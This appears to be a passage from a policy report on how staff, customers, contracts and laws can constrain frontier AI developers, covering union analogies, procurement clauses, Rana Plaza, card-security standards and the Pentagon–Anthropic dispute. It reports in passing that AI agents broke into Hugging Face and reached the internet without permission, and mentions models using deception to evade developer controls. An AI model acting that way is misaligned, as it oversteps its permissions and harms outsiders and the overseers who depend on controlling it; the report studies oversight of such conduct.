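OpenAI's employees made the strongest show of staff power at an AI developer when they got the board's dismissal of chief executive Sam Altman reversed. After the board dismissed him on 17 November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board resigned and reinstated him. Altman was back within four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

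The threat to quit was credible because almost all the employees made it and had other jobs to go to. Investors also wanted Altman back. Many employees had money at stake too, because the crisis put in doubt a deal that would have let them sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

The board had said that Altman was not consistently candid with it. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review later attributed his dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety, so the staff did not defeat a safety measure. But they did overrule the only body with the authority to dismiss the chief executive. If they were equally united, they could presumably stop a dangerous project, though in that case they would probably be acting against the investors and the value of their own shares.

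### Letters, resignations and dismissals in 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI progress if that became necessary. It did not ask any company to slow down at the time (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

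The letter put little pressure on managers, because they helped to write it and it did not threaten to withhold anybody's work. Its defenders can answer that pressuring one company would be pointless, because a developer that slowed down alone would lose ground to the others. If so, the staff were right to address the government. The letter could still be useful as evidence that people inside the companies also believe in the danger, which would make it harder for politicians to dismiss.

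Other employees resigned. Safety researchers left OpenAI and Anthropic in February (Barrett 2026, *AI safety shake-up*). Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, left over the Pentagon deal after months of urging stricter limits (Kanchwala 2026, *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'*). In September Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Two senior researchers still at Anthropic publicly supported some of Coxon's claims (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent.

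*AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk surged in the days after Coxon's post. Within a week, Amodei published his essay calling for a slowdown. But statements by the AI companies' chief executives also contributed to the surge, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused some training after their agents' break-ins. It is hard to find any sacrifice that either company made because Coxon left.

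Resignations can also make a company less careful. Suppose 20 of the 100 people working on a model at Ferrin, the invented developer, would object to a reckless test. If they all resign in protest, nobody left on the project would object. Sofia Liguori, an engineer who left DeepMind in October over its military contracts, first tried to change the company from inside, but she told Breese that the toll on her mental health became too great.

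Researchers who stayed at OpenAI raised concerns before it delayed GPT-6.1 Astra. This is the best evidence that staff can slow a frontier developer, though outsiders can't tell how much of the delay those concerns caused.

By 9 October OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. They say it punished them for being outspoken about safety, while the company says they mishandled sensitive information (Huo 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking to the press and say they followed the company's norms at the time. They also say the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak.

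Outsiders can't determine who is right. Even if OpenAI had good grounds, employees who don't know what is allowed may stop talking to outside evaluators. The three asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with such evaluators.

### What unions did for coal miners

Unions have a longer record of reducing physical danger in mines. In *Coal Mine Safety: Do Unions Make a Difference?* (2013), the law professor Alison Morantz compared union and non-union underground coal mines in the United States from 1993 to 2010. Unionisation was associated with 14 to 32 per cent fewer traumatic injuries, such as amputations and broken bones, and 29 to 83 per cent fewer deaths. The range for deaths is wide partly because deaths are much rarer than injuries.

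Union mines reported more minor injuries, however. Morantz attributes this to their miners being more willing to report them. The study therefore relies on severe injuries and deaths, which are harder to hide. Similarly, an AI developer whose staff felt safe reporting near misses might publish more incidents than a more dangerous rival.

The main difficulty is selection, because union mines differed from other mines in size, age and location. Morantz adjusted for many of these differences, but some that affect safety may not appear in the data. Unions might have survived mainly at mines with better managers, which would make the unions look more effective than they were. Or miners might have been keener to unionise where the work was dangerous, which would hide some of the unions' benefit. Mines rarely gain or lose a union, so researchers can seldom compare the same mine with and without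 one. Earlier studies of the 1970s and 1980s found no evidence that unions made mines safer.

Aaron Sojourner and Jooyoung Yang dealt with selection more directly in *Effects of Union Certification on Workplace-Safety Enforcement* (2022). They compared American workplaces, across industries, where a union had narrowly won an election with those where it had narrowly lost. The two groups should be similar in other ways, because a few votes decided the result. Where the union won, government safety inspectors visited more often, found more violations and imposed larger penalties. The study measured enforcement rather than injuries, but it supports one plausible reason for Morantz's result, that unions help inspectors do their job.

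A union can't prevent every disaster. Explosions killed 13 miners at a union mine in Alabama in 2001. In 2010 an explosion killed 29 at Upper Big Branch, a non-union mine in West Virginia. Federal investigators found that the company kept two sets of records and left hazards out of the set it showed inspectors.

### What miners can see and stop

Coal miners can measure methane, one of their worst dangers, with a handheld detector. The gas can explode when it makes up about 5 to 15 per cent of the air. Federal rules generally require a mine to cut power to equipment in the affected area at 1 per cent and to withdraw miners at 1.5 per cent. A miner with a reading of 1.5 per cent therefore doesn't have to persuade the manager that an explosion is likely.

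At mines under a United Mine Workers of America contract, a safety committee of miners can inspect the mine. If it finds an imminent danger, the company must remove people from the area. A member who abuses this power can be removed from the committee. The committee has the backing of federal inspectors, who must visit every underground mine at least four times a year and can close part of a mine.

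An AI safety team has no equivalent of the methane reading. It may notice that a model behaves oddly but be unable to say how much more likely a catastrophe has become. At OpenAI, even the agents' message board meant little to the leaders who handled the July outage. A safety team also can't see everything, because a developer may restrict a sensitive project to a few people and its agents produce far more text than anybody can read.

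Stopping dangerous work is also harder for an AI safety team than for miners. Coal production stops when miners leave, but a training run continues without the safety team, which may lack the authority to turn it off. Miners who shut down a dangerous tunnel are also protecting their own lives, whereas a safety team is mostly protecting strangers. American labour law gives special protection to employees who stop work because their own workplace is abnormally dangerous, but that protection wouldn't clearly cover researchers who feared what their model might do to a hospital.

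Staff could copy part of the miners' arrangement by bargaining over what happens when an easily recognised event occurs. For example, Ferrin's employees might ask for a committee that could stop any test in which an agent reached the open internet without permission. A technical standard could use the same trigger.

### What weakens staff power

Developers pay many researchers partly in shares, spread over several years. Suppose a researcher at Ferrin owns $1 million of shares and is due to receive another $3 million over the next three years. Resigning would cost her the $3 million. Even if she stayed, a protest that reduced Ferrin's value by 5 per cent would cost her $200,000. But once she can sell the shares she already owns, they can make her more independent, because she no longer needs the salary. Anthropic's listing may therefore make some of its employees freer to leave and give others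 more to lose.

Confidentiality terms can make that financial pressure much worse. In 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that people leaving OpenAI could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise never to criticise it. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused, believing it would cost him about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. After the report, OpenAI said it would not take the shares away and released former employees from the promise. The following month, The Hill reported that 13 current and former staff of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had asked developers to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks.

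Google DeepMind still had such a clause in 2026, and it lasted for life. Staff warned that it could silence people who wanted to raise safety concerns, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Liguori had been prepared to be fired, but said being sued was a different kind of risk. After she spoke out anyway, a Google executive told British staff in November that the company would not enforce the clause against former employees who criticised Google. This is a real concession, but it does not change how Google builds AI.

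British law already voids any agreement that prevents a worker from making a legally protected disclosure. But a worker who thinks a developer is reckless can't easily tell beforehand whether a court would protect a particular statement. Developers also have good reasons to guard technical details. They could address both problems by letting staff take any safety concern to a named outside auditor, who would have to keep those details confidential.

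Workers who are easy to replace have less power when they threaten to leave. In July 2026 union leaders delivered a petition from 4,500 Google workers asking for protection from layoffs, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026). People who fear for their jobs are unlikely to risk them over a safety test. DeepMind's researchers are in a better position. Union supporters told Steinhorn that the company worries about losing them and hasn't laid anyone off in years.

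AI may eventually make even these researchers replaceable. By June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's code. Suppose 300 of Ferrin's 1,000 equally productive researchers go on strike. If people do all the work, research falls by 30 per cent. If AI agents do 80 per cent of it and keep working during the strike, research falls by only 6 per cent. But if the strikers' agents need them to set tasks and check results, research still falls by 30 per cent, and it might fall further if only the strikers understand a vital system.

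AI agents can therefore write most of the code without replacing the staff, and employees may keep their power for as long as agents need supervision. Liguori thinks the companies behind Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT couldn't withstand a strike, because the systems need continuous maintenance. The DeepMind organisers want to win recognition before the company can claim that automation has made researchers replaceable. They could also borrow from the actors' contract and ask Google not to use AI agents to do strikers' work.

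## Buying AI on safety conditions

A developer that kept working through a strike would still need paying customers. Large customers often make suppliers accept conditions beyond price and quality. Tomei and colleagues point out that Walmart's and Apple's purchasing rules affect working conditions and pollution at factories around the world. An AI developer's customers could likewise refuse to sign contracts without safety terms, and leave if the developer broke those terms.

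### A purchase from start to finish

Halden, an invented hospital group, wants AI agents to book appointments and answer patients' questions. Its procurement officer expects to pay Ferrin, the invented developer, $50 million a year.

The officer first decides what not to buy. Halden might rule out agents that can change prescriptions or send records outside the hospital. This needs no cooperation from Ferrin, but it protects only Halden and its patients.

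Next the officer sets entry requirements, such as an outside audit, a certificate and proof of insurance that covers AI. These work better as pass-or-fail conditions than as part of a score, because if safety counts for 10 of 100 points, a supplier that scores zero on it can still win with a low enough price. However, there are so few frontier developers that a strict requirement could leave Halden with nobody to buy from.

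The officer then asks for evidence, usually with a questionnaire. A good question is what share of agent runs in internal security tests the developer monitored in the past three months, and who outside the company checked the figure. "Do you monitor your AI agents?" is a poor question, because OpenAI could truthfully have answered yes before the Hugging Face break-in.

American universities share HECVAT, a questionnaire for technology suppliers that gained questions about AI in 2025. A small college can use it to get answers that a large developer would never write for one small customer. But the developer writes the answers itself, so Halden should make them part of the contract, which would make a false answer a breach.

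The contract itself needs at least five safety terms, and Ferrin's lawyers will try to narrow each of them.

| Term | What Halden wants | How Ferrin might narrow it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incident notice | A warning within 72 hours of a listed event | List only events that affect Halden's data |
| Audit rights | The full report of a yearly independent audit | Offer the public summary |
| Model changes | 30 days' notice, with the old version available meanwhile | Exempt "routine" updates |
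| Liability | Payment for harm to Halden and its patients | Cap payments at one year's fees |
| Exit | Freedom to leave without charge after a breach, and help with moving data | Charge for the remaining years |

After signing, Halden has to keep checking the model. It could save 500 typical patient questions and rerun them whenever Ferrin updates the model. If wrong answers rose from 5 to 20, Halden could refuse the update.

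Halden also has to be ready to leave Ferrin, which has little reason to worry about the exit clause if moving would take Halden a year. Halden should keep its own copies of its instructions, test questions and records, and give a small part of the work to a second supplier.

### Two clauses

Suppose the contract contains this promise:

> The Supplier shall develop AI responsibly and make reasonable efforts to prevent serious harm.

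Halden could hardly enforce the clause. Ferrin could point to its safety team as proof of reasonable efforts, and Halden would have to show from outside Ferrin that those efforts fell short. Even if Halden succeeded, the clause doesn't specify a remedy.

A narrower clause would be much more useful:

> The Supplier must notify the Customer in writing within 72 hours after any employee learns that an AI agent operated by the Supplier, including one using an unreleased model, has reached the open internet or another organisation's computers without permission. If the Supplier does not, the Customer may end this contract without charge.

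This clause specifies an event, a deadline and a consequence, and a court could use dated records to decide whether Ferrin had complied. Under a similar clause, OpenAI should have told its customers by early June 2026 about the warning signs its staff saw in late May. That deadline fell about seven weeks before the company announced the break-in.

The clause still has weaknesses. Halden can't act on a missing notice if it never learns about the incident, so it needs an auditor to compare Ferrin's internal incident log with the notices Ferrin sent. The contract also has to define "permission", or Ferrin might argue that a vague instruction allowed everything the agent did. Halden could also ask for a large payment, but that would be harder to enforce than the right to leave, because courts may reject a payment that punishes the supplier out of proportion to the customer's interest.

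### What customers can threaten

If Ferrin's revenue is $50 billion a year, Halden provides 0.1 per cent of it. Two hundred customers each spending as much as Halden would provide $10 billion, or 20 per cent.

Suppose these customers want a safeguard that would cost Ferrin $150 million a year, and Ferrin earns 40 cents of profit on each dollar of revenue. Losing Halden would cost Ferrin $20 million in profit, so it would let Halden go rather than pay for the safeguard. Losing eight such customers would cost it $160 million, so it would pay for the safeguard instead. The 200 customers only need to convince Ferrin that eight of them, or 4 per cent, would leave.

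Switching costs may make that difficult. Suppose Halden would have to spend $15 million to test another model, retrain staff and get security approval, while the safeguard is worth only $500,000 a year to Halden. It would take 30 years to recover the cost of moving. Each customer would prefer to stay and let others leave.

The customers could solve this by sharing the cost. If eight moved, it would cost $120 million in total, or $600,000 for each of the 200 members. Each would recover that in a little over a year once Ferrin bought the safeguard. They would need a binding agreement, because otherwise any member could wait for the rest to pay. They would also need legal advice, since an agreement among competitors to boycott a supplier can break competition law. Publishing the same requirement and deciding separately whether to leave would be safer.

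The threat also depends on customers having an alternative. If one rival already has the safeguard, they can switch to it. If none of the main developers has it, they have to threaten to do without frontier AI, which would cost them far more than $15 million each.

### Dangers that a product test cannot find

Halden can use its 500 questions to detect a bad booking agent, but not to find out what an unreleased prototype is doing inside Ferrin. The notice clause covers such a prototype, but Halden has little reason of its own to insist on that coverage. If Ferrin offered a $1 million discount to remove the words "including one using an unreleased model", Halden would probably accept, and the people the prototype might hurt would have no part in the negotiation.

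Clothing brands have faced a similar problem, because a shirt can be good even if the factory that made it is about to collapse.

### Rana Plaza

On 24 April 2013 Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka in Bangladesh, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. At least two of the five garment factories inside had been audited under a code of conduct used by European brands. One of the auditors was TÜV Rheinland, the firm that PIP deceived over its breast implants. The audits covered working conditions but not the building's structural soundness. Cracks had appeared the day before the collapse, and a bank on a lower floor sent its staff home, but garment workers were told to come back.

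Better-run audits might have helped, but only with a wider scope. Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 factory audits from many countries in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016). Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit, when they had visited the factory before, and when they had less training. The audits also differed in other ways, so the study is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment, but it supports the same conclusion.

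After the collapse, more than 200 mostly European brands signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with two international unions. The Accord's engineers inspected about 1,600 factories and published their findings. Brands had to help make repairs affordable and stop buying from factories that refused to carry them out. If a brand broke its promises, the unions could take it to binding arbitration. They brought two such cases in 2016, and both brands settled. One agreed to pay $2.3 million, mostly for repairs.

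Walmart, Gap and other North American companies objected to the Accord's legal obligations and formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which had 29 members at its largest. Like the Accord, the Alliance inspected factories and cut off those that would not make repairs. But unions were not parties to it, so they could not take a member to arbitration.

By the end of 2018, when the Alliance closed, each group reported that factories had fixed about nine-tenths of the hazards its inspectors had found. Those figures don't show that binding promises led to more repairs. The two groups inspected different sets of factories, though some factories supplied members of both, and each group reported its own results. The legally binding Accord seems to have lasted better. Brands and unions signed successor agreements, while the Alliance left a smaller monitoring body.

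Factories that supplied neither group came under a government programme, and repairs there were much slower. This suggests buyers made a difference, but those factories also tended to be smaller and have less money.

Laura Boudreau found stronger evidence in a randomised trial, *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (2024). Bangladeshi law required garment factories to have safety committees of workers and managers, but many factories ignored the rule or had committees that did little. Boudreau worked with the Alliance to study 84 factories that supplied its members. The Alliance enforced the rule at about half, chosen at random, and at the others later.

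Enforcement made factories comply more fully with the law and slightly improved indicators of safety. Boudreau found no sign that it reduced employment, wages or productivity. Most of the improvement came from better-managed factories, so pressure from buyers may have less effect on poorly managed ones, which need it most.

All 84 factories already supplied Alliance members and faced the Alliance's building inspections, so the trial measures only the effect of enforcing one more rule. The Alliance was also enforcing an existing law, whereas an AI buyer would often have to write the rule as well as enforce it.

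Clothing brands could threaten their suppliers much more easily than Halden can threaten Ferrin. A few brands might buy most of a factory's output, and they could switch to another factory. The brands also used that power to demand lower prices. Mark Anner found in *Binding Power* (2018) that the prices brands paid Bangladeshi factories had fallen 13 per cent since the collapse, which left factories with less money for repairs.

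### The card networks' security standard

Visa, Mastercard and the other card networks have bargaining power that most AI customers lack, because few shops can do without card payments. In 2004 the networks agreed on a common security standard, known as PCI DSS, for companies that handle card data. It requires them, for example, to encrypt card numbers sent over public networks and to restrict which staff can see them. The largest merchants need a yearly assessment, while most small ones fill in a self-assessment questionnaire.

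The card networks enforce the standard through a chain of contracts. Visa can fine a shop's bank, and the bank can pass the fine on to the shop or stop processing its card payments. In 2007 Visa began fining banks up to $25,000 a month for each large merchant that did not comply. Visa reported that by the end of that year more than three-quarters of the largest American merchants had shown that they complied, up from a minority in 2006.

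That is good evidence that merchants completed the paperwork, but weaker evidence that they became more secure against theft. The retailer Target passed its assessment in September 2013, and within three months thieves had stolen about 40 million card numbers from it. After an earlier theft, from the payment processor Heartland, a Visa executive said that no company had been found compliant at the time it was breached. Thefts can't be evidence against the standard if investigators always find a lapse afterwards.

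A change in who paid for fraud had a clearer effect. From October 2015, American shops without chip-card readers generally had to pay for fraud committed with counterfeit cards, which banks had usually covered before. Visa reported that counterfeit fraud at merchants that had installed the readers had fallen 87 per cent by March 2019. Some criminals moved to online shopping, where a chip reader doesn't help.

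Card networks can also trace the source of a leak. If thousands of stolen cards were all used at the same shop in March, the banks can see that the leak was probably there. Halden has no similar way to discover that an agent has escaped at Ferrin. The networks and their banks also lose money from card fraud, whereas Halden may lose nothing when Ferrin's agent attacks a stranger.

### Government as a customer

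A government has more reason than Halden to care about strangers, since many of them are its citizens. It can also be a very large customer. Tomei and colleagues describe the American military, whose budget is $916 billion, as the world's largest single customer. They argue that its purchasing rules have made suppliers improve their technology and reliability, but that the cost of complying can keep smaller companies out.

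The Pentagon already makes many contractors show that they protect sensitive information, and has begun to require outside assessments from some of them instead of accepting their word. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require frontier AI audits in the same way, with the strictest requirements in fields such as health and defence. They would also make frontier developers that sell to governments carry insurance that explicitly covers AI.

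But a government can use the same power for other aims. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standard of ideological neutrality. Contracts had to make the supplier pay the cost of removing its model if the agency ended the contract because the model broke the rules. Halden would want a similar clause for cases where a supplier fails to disclose that a model has escaped.

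### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon tried to use its position as a customer to remove a developer's limits on its AI. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute began. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon told the company to let the military use its Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It said that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous weapons, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do for surveillance.

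Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing either limit. In that respect, the limits resembled Halden's notice clause without an auditor. The Pentagon still thought them important enough to fight over, perhaps because officials expected to have to obey them.

On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to drop the limits. When it refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems, and said no military contractor could do any business with it.

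The Pentagon argued that a military can't depend on a supplier that might restrict its operations. One official said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to the limits. Officials also feared that the company might secretly alter its models. Anthropic replied that it could not access, change or shut down a model once the military had installed it.

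Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier it liked, but found that the government had gone far beyond that and had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. Days before calling the company a risk, Hegseth had threatened to use emergency powers to force it to supply the military, which made little sense if he feared sabotage.

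An appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result in a separate case. On 25 September it voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under another law, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The majority said the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was not meant for a contractor that enforces its restrictions openly. The ruling left Judge Lin's decision in force.

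On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed several panels that sided with the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The government has not been united. Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist on 3 September despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

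Neither ruling obliges the Pentagon to keep buying Claude, but even the Pentagon could not leave quickly. In March it gave its departments 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and in mid-September it was still preparing to move its classified work elsewhere by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Judge Lin's temporary order may have reduced the urgency. A hospital group with fewer engineers should also expect to switch slowly.

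The contract was worth at most $100 million a year, or 0.2 per cent of revenue for a developer of Ferrin's size. The threat to Anthropic's other sales was much larger. The company estimated that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, but it kept both limits. The Pentagon got the terms it wanted from Google and other developers, so Anthropic's refusal had more effect on which companies supplied the military than on what the military could do with AI.

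### How other customers reacted

The Pentagon's measures worried Anthropic's other customers. More than 100 business customers contacted the company about them, and one partner switched to a rival's model for a contract with the US Food and Drug Administration. The government later told the court that military contractors could still use Claude for other work, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

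By contrast, there is little public evidence that customers changed what they bought after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI said its customers' data was safe, and it was unclear which rival would be safer. Some customers may also have been waiting for their contracts to end.

The contrast fits the idea that customers react faster to a threat to their own business than to harm to strangers. But Anthropic had a reason to count worried customers, because it needed to prove its losses in court, while OpenAI had no reason to publish such a count. A customer that asked OpenAI to monitor its own internal tests, and left when OpenAI refused, would be more convincing evidence.

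## Whether private control delays or prepares public regulation

A customer's contract binds only the developer that signs it, and only until the contract ends, whereas a law can also bind developers that have no careful customers, insurers or investors. Private control may affect whether such a law passes and how strict it is, but people disagree about whether it helps or hinders regulation.

The argument that private control delays law has four steps:

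1. Voters and officials hear that companies have adopted safeguards.
2. They conclude that the danger is small or that the companies are dealing with it.
3. They stop pressing for a law, or accept a weaker one.
4. The safeguards protect the public less than the law would have done.

If the fourth step is false, and the companies' precautions work as well as the law would have, the public loses little by not having the law.

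The opposite argument is that private control prepares for public regulation. Legislators can't require a test that nobody has invented, or choose a sensible limit without data. Companies and their auditors can develop the tests, collect the data and train the people who will later enforce a law. This helps only if legislators can see the results and are willing to require more than companies found convenient. Hadfield and Freedman point out that a company that has already paid for a safeguard may also want a law, because a universal minimum stops careless rivals from undercutting it.

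Both arguments can be right about the same safeguard. A law might pass sooner because companies had shown what was possible, but require no more than they were already doing.

### Experiments on support for a law

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested the first argument on activists, government officials and ordinary voters, three groups that often demand environmental laws. The activists included 2,374 people connected with the Audubon Society, an American bird conservation group, and people who had signed a petition on climate change.

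The researchers first asked whether the government should adopt a strict rule, such as requiring every new car to travel at least 60 miles per gallon by 2020. They then asked again, supposing that carmakers had voluntarily promised something less. The "deep" promise was 50 miles per gallon, and the "shallow" one was 40, close to the existing federal standard. In some versions of the question all carmakers made the promise, and in others only half did. The other five issues were tuna fishing, genetically modified food, plastic packaging, wind turbines and neonicotinoids, a group of insecticides that can harm bees.

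The researchers used the answers to simulate contests over regulation (Malhotra 2019). Supporters of the strict rule won 68 per cent of the contests when companies did nothing, 16 per cent when the whole industry made a shallow promise, and 4 per cent when it made a deep one. The shallow promise therefore had about four-fifths of the effect of the deep one. When only half the companies took part, the effect was slight. The experiment didn't test any level of participation between half and all, so it can't show how many companies could stay out before the effect disappeared.

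By contrast, David Dana and Janice Nadler's *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (*Journal of Empirical Legal Studies*, 2019) found that commitments by individual companies could moderately increase support for government regulation, particularly among conservatives. In *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023) contrast this finding with the earlier one.

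Kim and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own, with more than 2,800 people chosen to resemble the American population. In the first, reading about Coca-Cola's real pledges on plastic waste had no significant effect on support for laws requiring refundable deposits on bottles. In the second, reading about Walmart's efforts on neonicotinoids raised support for regulation by about 3 points out of 100. People who read about Walmart were more likely to think that the problem was already being fixed, which was associated with less support for a law. But they also thought Walmart was less likely to oppose the law, which was associated with more support. The two effects largely offset each other.

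The number of companies involved may explain why the results differ. When one company acts, it shows that a precaution is affordable, but its rivals still need a law to make them adopt it, whereas a law can look unnecessary if every company acts. This can't be the whole explanation, because Kim and colleagues also repeated the whole-industry experiment and found no effect in the full sample. Among people who passed a check that they had absorbed the information, support fell by less than 2 points.

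The effect on voters therefore looks small or fragile. But Kim and colleagues surveyed only the public, so they did not retest the activists and officials whom the original study also found easy to satisfy. They note that their experiments provide little evidence about whether making pledges helps a company persuade regulators when it lobbies them directly.

Opportunities to invest responsibly don't seem to weaken people's support for regulation much either. *Green Investing and Political Behavior* (2026) describes an experiment conducted shortly before a Swiss referendum on a climate law. Offering people a chance to invest in a climate-friendly fund did not reduce their support for climate regulation, measured by voting intentions and political donations, and may have increased it slightly. A repeat in the United Kingdom gave similar results.

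None of these experiments was about AI. Voluntary promises about AI have been common since 2023, but they have not satisfied the public. Hadfield and Freedman cite a survey in which nearly 70 per cent of American adults said the government was doing too little to regulate AI. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that people across seven countries preferred, on average, to give authority over AI to governments rather than private bodies. But Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by technology companies, and Indians and South Africans had no significant preference.

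### When companies act before a regulator

Companies may also time their promises to head off a law. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models a company that can regulate itself, activists who can boycott it, and a regulator that can impose a rule. Each may wait, hoping another will act first.

If a company regulates itself, the government saves the cost of writing and enforcing a rule. But the chance that it will do so also gives the regulator a reason to wait. Suppose a rule would cost the government $40 million and the unregulated activity does $10 million of harm a month. If the company fixes the problem after two months, the public bears $20 million of harm and avoids the $40 million cost. If the company takes a year, the harm reaches $120 million, and the public would have been better off with an immediate rule.

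When no regulator is active, a company regulates itself to prevent or end a boycott. This private pressure helps activists and hurts the company, because it would otherwise have done nothing. If a regulator is active, the company regulates itself to prevent a law. That leaves activists worse off and benefits the company, because it can offer something cheaper than the law would have required.

In Egorov and Harstad's 2015 version, a boycott makes self-regulation more likely when there is no regulator, but makes public regulation more likely when there is one. If the model applies to AI, hospitals that boycotted a developer might speed up a law even if the developer refused to change.

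American AI developers face a mixture of the two cases, since several states are legislating while the federal government has mostly preferred voluntary agreements. A legislature can limit the delay by passing a rule with a fixed starting date and letting companies propose a better way to comply before then, but it has to keep to that date. The European Union postponed the starting date of its rules for high-risk AI, partly because the private standards were late.

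### The law in December 2026

Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI, and Congress is considering three major proposals.

| Law or proposal | Status | Who checks the developer | Main power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Mostly the developer, which reports to the state | Fines |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Mostly the developer, which reports to the state | Fines |
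| Illinois' SB 315 | In force from 1 January 2027 | An auditor the developer hires, from 2028 | Fines |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in the House | Licensed verification organisations | Blocking dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Bill in the Senate | Licensed verification organisations | Approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in the House | Government evaluators inside the company | Safety standards, blocking releases, liability |

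The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the state laws as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident and New York gives them 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

The definition of an incident may matter more than the reporting deadline. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the California and New York definitions generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, though they also cover a model that uses deception to evade its developer's controls. The agents that broke into Hugging Face injured nobody, so a developer's duty to report a similar break-in might depend on whether its agents had deceived it. A federal draft, the Great American AI Act, would drop the requirement of actual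 harm and cover developers with more than $50 million in revenue, a tenth of the main threshold in the state laws.

The federal government also tests models under a framework that is officially voluntary. A June 2026 executive order invited developers to give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release, and said this was not a licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes this system as licensing in practice. Outsiders can't easily judge how strict the framework is, because in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about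 it, according to The Information.

In September the White House announced another voluntary arrangement, an accord with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). At the launch the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). In December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The accord is still nonbinding (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*).

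Malhotra and colleagues' results suggest that this accord could weaken demand for a law more than the planned standards authority would, which would start with only three developers. So far the accord has not stopped legislators from proposing stricter laws. Two of the three federal proposals appeared in the same week as the December deadlines. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest, partly because it could limit how fast developers increase their models' capabilities and require people to oversee automated AI research.

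Most of that bill would take effect 18 months after it passed, which is a long time given how fast AI agents are improving. The commerce secretary's power to halt a model by emergency order would take effect much sooner.

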